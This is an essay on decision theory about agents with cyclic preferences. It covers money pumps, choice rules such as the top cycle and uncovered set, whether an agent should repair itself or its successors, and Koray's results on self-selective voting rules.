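A weak point in the defence of holistic reasoning is that Alice rejects A less three cents because A is available, even though she will not get A. After declining the first trade, she will end up with B or C, because on the last morning she prefers C to A. A sophisticated reasoner will say that an outcome she will never choose should not count. Ahmed replies that only her own choices keep her from getting A.

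Whichever of them is right, holistic reasoning does not help the agent with six candidates. It protects Alice because it leads her to choose a safe branch, but none of the three platforms is safe.

### Is the loss a cost or a fault in the preferences?

Williamson, who proposed the Least Bad rule, holds that an agent may rationally accept a loss of this kind. The six-candidate menu gives this view some support. The defect in C′ may be tiny, whereas an agent that removed the cycle by reversing its preference for C over A would have to take A every time those two were its only options. If the agent cares a good deal about the difference between A and C, it may lose less by occasionally accepting a defect.

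The view also weakens the argument that one could talk the agent out of its rule. That argument identifies a fault the agent can recognise, but it doesn't show that another rule would serve the agent better. The agent could admit the fault and keep the rule if every replacement would be worse for it.

The defect in C′ can be any size as long as C′ still beats A, so an agent with strong preferences around the cycle could lose a lot in a single tree. Small losses also add up if the agent faces such trees often, or if someone constructs them on purpose.

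The orthodox conclusion is that cyclic preferences are themselves irrational. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a supposed requirement of rationality is genuine if agents who violate it, but are otherwise rational, would knowingly end up paying for what they could have kept for free. The six-candidate menu fits this pattern. If an agent can rank all its candidates, perhaps with ties, and always takes the best, the problem does not arise. At least one platform must offer a candidate that is best overall, and the agent would take only such candidates from that platform, so it can follow its pairwise preferences, refuse every spoiled copy and meet Ahmed's standard all at once.

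Ahmed objects that the usual money pumps are evidence only against combining cyclic preferences with a particular way of choosing between branches. Alice could keep her cyclic preferences and avoid the loss by choosing differently between branches. This objection does not apply to the six-candidate menu, where the agent loses on every branch. But the derivation assumes that the agent refuses spoiled copies when the originals are available. An agent that uses the top cycle has the same cyclic preferences but does not refuse spoiled copies, so it never defeats itself in Ahmed's sense.

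So we can blame the cyclic preferences only if we hold that it is irrational to accept A′ from a menu that includes A. Ahmed gives little weight to such judgements when they rest on intuition alone, because someone who doesn't share the intuition has no reason to change. But anyone who is confident in the judgement has an argument against cyclic preferences that works however the agent reasons about its later choices.

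## What happens when the candidates would themselves make choices?

A successor has preferences and will make its own choices. An agent with cyclic preferences might therefore hope to leave its decision to one whose preferences are not cyclic, but it would first have to choose among several such successors.

### The cycle carries over

In the three-candidate cycle, the agent can repair itself by reversing any one of its three preferences. The table names each repaired agent after what it would take from the full menu:

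| Agent | Ranking | From A, B | From B, C | From A, C | From A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | none | A | B | C | any of the three |
| A-chooser | A, B, C | A | B | A | A |
| B-chooser | B, C, A | B | B | C | B |
| C-chooser | C, A, B | A | C | C | C |

The present agent judges these successors by what they would bring about. If o(S) is the outcome that successor S would choose, then

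S beats T if and only if o(S) beats o(T).

When the successor will choose from the full menu, the three repaired agents therefore beat one another in the same cycle as A, B and C, so the agent's original preferences do not identify a best repair. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) compares voting rules in the same way, with each voter preferring the rule that would select the option they like better.

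The argument holds for any number of candidates, as long as each would choose a different outcome. The menu of successors is then the menu of outcomes with new names, so a neutral rule accepts the successor who would choose A exactly when it accepts A.

The strengths of the preferences can break the deadlock. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate loses only once, and reversing that loss puts it first. Williamson's rule Least Bad therefore picks each candidate that would come first if one of the weakest preferences were reversed. For example, Patricia's preference for C over A has strength 100, and her other two preferences each have strength 10. Under this rule, she could become a B-chooser or a C-chooser but not an A-chooser.

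### Comparing a repaired agent with an unrepaired one

An unrepaired agent that follows a neutral rule may choose any of the three candidates from the full menu. To compare staying unrepaired with a repair, the present agent must also assume something about how it would choose or how it values an open choice.

If the agent knows that it breaks ties alphabetically, it knows it would take A, so it is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming an A-chooser. If it would pick at random, it could compare its chances of doing better and worse. Compared with any one of the repaired agents, it has one chance in three of doing better, one in three of doing worse, and one in three of doing the same, so it has no preference. Fishburn's cautious way of comparing sets also gives no preference, because the agent neither prefers A to both B and C nor prefers both of them to A.

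Strengths again make a difference. For Patricia, an equal chance of A, B or C compares with A for certain as follows:

(0 − 10 + 100)/3 = 30

The result is 0 against B and −30 against C. She would rather become a C-chooser than stay unrepaired, and would rather stay unrepaired than become an A-chooser.

The comparison changes if the successor will face only two of the candidates. As the table shows, each repaired agent goes against the present agent's preference on one pair, while the unrepaired agent always follows it. So even if the present agent doesn't know which pair its successor will face, staying unrepaired is never worse by the present agent's preferences and sometimes better. A repair can be an improvement only if the successor may face a larger menu or a series of choices.

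### What every possible repair would choose

The agent could consider all the repairs, rather than settle on one, and accept whatever at least one repaired successor would choose. Duggan proposed a construction of this kind. It deletes strict preferences until the rest are orderly, removing no more than necessary, and accepts the candidates that remain unbeaten. It repeats this for every possible way of making the deletions and pools the results.

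If "orderly" means free of cycles, the construction gives the top cycle of any tournament. If X is unbeaten after some deletion but Y originally beat X, restoring that preference must complete a cycle, because otherwise the deletion would have been unnecessary. A chain of preferences therefore leads from X to Y. X directly beats every candidate that did not beat it, so a chain leads from X to every other candidate.

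Conversely, suppose X reaches every other candidate. The agent can keep a branching set of chains from X to each of the others. Restoring any preference against X would then complete a cycle, so X stays unbeaten no matter how many other preferences the agent restores.

The agent can also reverse the deleted preferences, which gives a complete ranking with the same candidate at the top. The top cycle therefore consists of the favourites of all the repaired successors in which undoing any one reversal would bring back a cycle.

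This includes A′, the spoiled copy of A, because one such successor ranks the candidates A′, B, C, A. That ranking reverses the preferences for A over B, A over A′, and C over A′. Undoing any one of these reversals creates a cycle, although reversing only the preference for B over C would have removed every original cycle. A repair can therefore change more preferences than necessary even if each change is needed given the others.

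Requiring the remaining preferences to be transitive does not exclude A′ either. If the agent keeps only its preferences for C over A and A′ over B, it cannot restore any others. For instance, restoring A over A′ would require C to beat A′ and therefore B, but the agent prefers B to C. This leaves A′ unbeaten, so the construction accepts it. In a tournament, this version accepts every uncovered candidate and sometimes others from the top cycle.

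Counting only the repairs with the fewest reversals is stricter, but there may still be a great many. Suppose *k* three-candidate cycles are stacked in order, so that every member of an earlier cycle beats every member of a later one. The agent has to reverse one preference in each cycle and can choose any of three, so there are

3^*k*

smallest repairs. With ten cycles, the menu has 30 candidates and 59,049 smallest repairs, but only three different top choices, all from the first cycle. If the successor will choose once from the full menu, the agent is indifferent among the 19,683 repairs that lead to each of those choices. The differences between them matter only if the first cycle might not be available.

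Missing preferences, like cycles, can leave an agent with several possible repairs. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a program that finds the complete rankings closest to a given set of preferences, counting each preference it adds or removes as one change. With four options, an average of about 3.4 rankings tied for closest, and the average rose with the number of options. These figures include cases with missing preferences. An agent with no preferences among *n* options has *n*! equally close rankings, because nothing favours one over another.

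### When the agent may stay as it is

An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences may have to expect the simple money pump, which takes it from A to C, then to B, then to A′. Suppose it receives all three offers regardless of its answers. An A-chooser refuses them all and remains A. A C-chooser becomes C and refuses the other two offers. A B-chooser becomes C and then B, but refuses to become A′.

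The present agent can therefore become A, B or C through the repairs, or A′ if it stays unrepaired. It has the same options if it is already A′ and can either stay that way or become A, B or C.

The top cycle contains all four candidates, so it permits the agent to keep its present form, A′. The uncovered set excludes A′, because A covers it, but does not settle which of A, B and C should replace it. It even permits a change to B, although the agent prefers A′ to B.

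Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a condition that rules out this change. They consider the usual demand for an option at least as good as every other too strict in some circumstances, and ask only that a choice be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo. Game theorists call this individual rationality. With A′ as the reference, it excludes B:

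| Requirement | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| In the top cycle | A, B, C or A′ |
| Uncovered | A, B or C |
| No worse than A′ | A, C or A′ |
| Uncovered and no worse than A′ | A or C |

If the agent has to choose only once, combining the two requirements works well here, because the agent removes its defect without accepting a successor it likes less than its present self.

If the choice recurs and the status quo changes each time, the agent can still cycle through the same options. After becoming A, it may change to C, then to B, and then back to A, because each is better than the one before. Bossert and Suzumura give an example with the same structure, in which every choice satisfies their condition but a person still moves round a three-option cycle by always switching to an option they prefer to the current one.

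To exclude such behaviour, they require the preferences that explain the choices to be acyclic. They prove that a complete ranking without ties can also explain any choices that acyclic preferences can explain in this sense. An agent with cyclic preferences that chooses this way therefore behaves as if it had been repaired.

The agent can also stop cycling by always comparing each candidate with the successor it started from. If A′ remains the reference, the agent may become A and then C, but not B, because A′ beats B. It doesn't want to return to A, so it stays at C.

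However, the result then depends on where the agent began. An agent that started as B′, a spoiled copy of B, would end up as A, and one that started as C′ would end up as B. Each successor would also have to keep applying a standard set by a program that no longer exists. An agent could adopt such a standard to make sure it stops somewhere, but its preferences among A, B and C give it no other reason to favour the result.

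### Does the agent have a reason to reform?

The losses an agent can suffer from a cycle do not by themselves give it a reason to become coherent. AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Katja Grace, points out that the agent could instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good.

In the pump, the agent prefers A to A′, which suggests that going from A to A′ was a mistake. But it also prefers C to A, B to C, and A′ to B, which suggests that each step was an improvement. The agent needs some reason to revise the three preferences that led to the loss and keep its preference for A over A′. Without such a reason, its preferences support becoming less coherent as much as they support becoming more coherent.

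Whether A′ is an acceptable successor depends on the rule the agent uses to choose from a cycle. Under the top cycle, A′ is acceptable even though the agent prefers A to it, because a chain of preferred steps leads from A through C and B to A′. The uncovered set excludes A′ because A covers it, so an agent that uses this rule has a reason to avoid ending up as A′, whatever it thinks of the steps leading there.

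But the pump supports reform only if the agent can become an A-chooser or a C-chooser. The B-chooser has no cycle and never pays the fee, yet it ends up as B, and the present agent prefers A′ to B. By the original preferences, becoming a B-chooser is therefore worse than keeping the cycle and paying. An agent about to become a B-chooser would have reason to choose the less coherent successor instead.

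The agent could also keep its preferences and change how it makes decisions. Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that this should be the default response to the money pump. Such a change can protect the agent from the pump, but it does not make any of A, B or C better than the other two.

An agent might instead want coherence for its own sake. Joe Carlsmith asks why people who do not believe in independent ethical facts should make their values consistent. He is not satisfied by either a brute preference for consistency or the wish to avoid money pumps. A brute preference would give the present agent a reason to reform, but it would count equally in favour of all three repaired agents. The present agent would prefer each of them to remaining unrepaired, but its preferences among the three would still be cyclic.

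AI Impacts expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self but to be less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve, but it would be unlikely to develop an unrelated wish to ride a dolphin. AI Impacts also expects reformed agents to pursue their goals more effectively, because they waste less effort working against themselves. A company wastes effort in this way when it keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who wants something different.

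The prediction about resemblance is less informative for a three-candidate cycle. A price of twelve lies between ten and fifteen, but no ranking of A, B and C is a natural compromise between the three repairs. Each repair preserves two of the agent's three preferences, so the resulting agents all resemble the present one equally well. After any repair, the agent may well pursue A, B or C more effectively, but that doesn't determine which it should pursue.

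The agent may also be able to use its beliefs about which options really are better, whatever it currently prefers. Nissan-Rozen's *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) examines someone who accepts that preferences should be transitive, discovers that their own are not, and holds beliefs about an independent "better than" relation. It seems reasonable for these beliefs to guide how the person makes their preferences transitive. Nissan-Rozen states two natural conditions for such guidance and proves that, with infinitely many options, a person who follows them must end up indifferent between all but two.

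This result is awkward for anyone who expects a reformed agent to stay much as it was. An agent that is indifferent among almost all its options is consistent, but its preferences are of little help in choosing. However, the theorem does not apply to a finite menu. Also, an agent that thinks only of its own preferences has no beliefs about an independent relation that the repair would have to respect.

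Reasoning may also fail to remove a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. From the first two preferences, it can infer that it should prefer A to C. But adding that preference doesn't remove its preference for C over A, so the agent still has to give up a preference. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019), which formalizes the philosopher John Broome's theory, presents negative results about whether reasoning can achieve consistency.

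An agent that regarded its comparisons as uncertain beliefs could break the cycle by reversing the one it trusted least. *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* makes a related argument that a plausible account of reasoning about which acts are morally better requires moral beliefs that come in degrees. Degrees of confidence would not help the agent if it were equally sure of all three comparisons, or if they were settled preferences that it could not regard as mistaken.

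### The price of going transitive

The agent may also decide, as Williamson's view allows, that it would lose less by keeping a cycle than by repairing it. Whether that makes sense depends on how often the agent will meet money pumps, how often it will face the pair where a repair would change its choice, and how strong its preferences are.

For an example, suppose each preference in the cycle has strength 100 and a defect makes a candidate worse by 1. The agent compares itself with an A-chooser occasion by occasion and averages the strengths. A pump may start from any of the three candidates with equal probability:

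| Pump starts from | Unrepaired agent ends as | A-chooser ends as | Advantage of the A-chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A′ | A | 1 |
| B | B′ | A | 101 |
| C | C′ | A | −99 |

The average advantage is 1, which is the size of the defect. The large gain when the pump starts from B almost cancels the large loss when it starts from C. But the A-chooser also takes A when its only options are A and C, and by the present agent's standards A is 100 worse than C. If nothing else is at stake, this repair is worthwhile only if pumps are more than 100 times as common as choices between A and C.

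Patricia has more to gain from the right repair. If she becomes a C-chooser, her average advantage in a pump is

(101 − 9 + 1)/3 = 31,

and it costs her only 10 to take C from the pair of B and C. Reform is worthwhile for her once pumps are about a third as common as that pair. A lopsided cycle therefore gives an agent a much better reason to reform than a symmetric one, and also tells it more about how to do so.

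These calculations assume that the agent can average the strengths of its preferences over different occasions and that it falls for the pumps. If it can avoid most of them by refusing the offers or, as Ahmed suggests, by binding itself in advance, it has less to gain from reform.

### Would a rule choose itself?

A self-modifying agent could also replace its choice rule. It would presumably use its present rule to compare the alternatives, and might conclude that it should use a different one.

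When preferences are cyclic, any rule that always picks exactly one candidate and follows the agent's preference on every pair will require the agent to replace that rule. Suppose the rule picks A from the full menu, while a rival rule would pick C, which the agent prefers to A. If these are the only two rules available, choosing between them means choosing between A and C, so the agent's own rule requires it to adopt the rival. The same happens on every menu without an unbeaten candidate, because some rival rule would pick a candidate that beats the chosen one.

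Koray (2000) studied this problem for voting in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*. Each voter ranks the options without ties, and a voting rule picks one option. Voters also rank the voting rules by the options those rules would pick. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it picks itself from every finite set of rules that includes it, whatever the voters' rankings of the options. When several rules would pick the same option, the rule only needs to pick itself under at least one way of breaking the ties.

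A rule is *unanimous* if it picks an option whenever all voters rank it first. Koray proved that a neutral, unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

Koray and Slinko show how an ordinary rule fails. Three voters rank five options, and the *Borda rule* gives each option four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to zero:

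| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | *a* | *a* | *e* |
| 2nd | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| 3rd | *c* | *c* | *c* |
| 4th | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| 5th | *e* | *e* | *a* |

The Borda rule picks *b*, which has nine points to eight for *a*. Voter 1 would pick *a*, so when the voters choose between the Borda rule and letting voter 1 decide everything, they are in effect choosing between *b* and *a*. Two of the three prefer *a*. With only two alternatives, the Borda rule gives the same result as majority vote, so it picks the dictatorship over itself.

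The proof first shows that self-selection implies contraction consistency, meaning that if a rule picks *x* from the full menu, it also picks *x* from any smaller menu that contains *x*. For each other option on the smaller menu, there is a rival rule that would pick it. Choosing among the original rule and these rivals is then the same as choosing from the smaller menu, so a rule that picks itself must also pick *x* there. Koray and Slinko then follow the ideas in Arrow's proof of his impossibility theorem to show that a single voter is decisive.

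It can be easier for a rule to pick itself over a full range of rivals than over just one. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters rank four options, and four rules would each pick a different one. The voters' rankings of the rules then match their rankings of the options, so every rule picks itself. The tests a rule can fail are those in which the rivals would pick only some of the options.

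Hermida-Rivera shows in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) that Koray's conclusion follows even if a rule is tested against only one rival at a time. Countries usually compare their voting system with a single alternative when deciding whether to change it, as the United Kingdom did in 2011, and an agent considering a particular modification would make the same kind of comparison. Koray's conclusion can be avoided when voters' rankings always produce a strong majority winner. The majority rule then picks itself, and it is the only unanimous and neutral rule that does so while treating all voters alike.

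When one agent weighs several criteria, the criteria take the place of the voters. A dictatorship is a rule under which one criterion, such as speed, always determines the choice. This may be less objectionable than a political dictatorship, since criteria have no right to be counted. It also removes the cycle, because a single criterion ranks the candidates in order. But an agent that also cares about accuracy and running cost would have to ignore both whenever they conflicted with speed.

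The theorem does not directly cover the top cycle or the uncovered set, because these rules can accept several candidates, while Koray's rules must pick one. Koray and Slinko report that allowing several winners leads back to the Condorcet rule, which picks the option that beats all the others, if there is one. An agent whose preferences form an unbeaten cycle has no such option. If the agent applies a neutral rule to the three rules that would pick A, B and C respectively, it accepts all three rules, just as it accepts all three candidates.

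Koray's theorem also demands more than a single agent may need. A rule must pass its test for every possible set of rankings and against every rival, including rules that nobody would seriously consider. Koray and Slinko therefore limit the rivals to rules that never pick a Pareto-dominated option. With at least three voters, this adds only one kind of self-selective rule, which removes the Pareto-dominated options and picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. They regard this as a reasonable arrangement for a society, since it gives nobody an unfair advantage. An agent using this rule with speed as the chosen criterion would pick the slowest of the successors that no other successor beats on every criterion.

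Limiting the rivals does not help a rule that picks A from the three-candidate cycle if a rule that would pick C is still among them. The agent could keep its rule if it cared about how it chooses as well as the result. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy on voters who care about both, and who might object to a dictatorship even when it benefits them. Such an agent would not rank its successors by their outcomes alone, so its preferences over successors would not have to be cyclic, even if its preferences over outcomes were.
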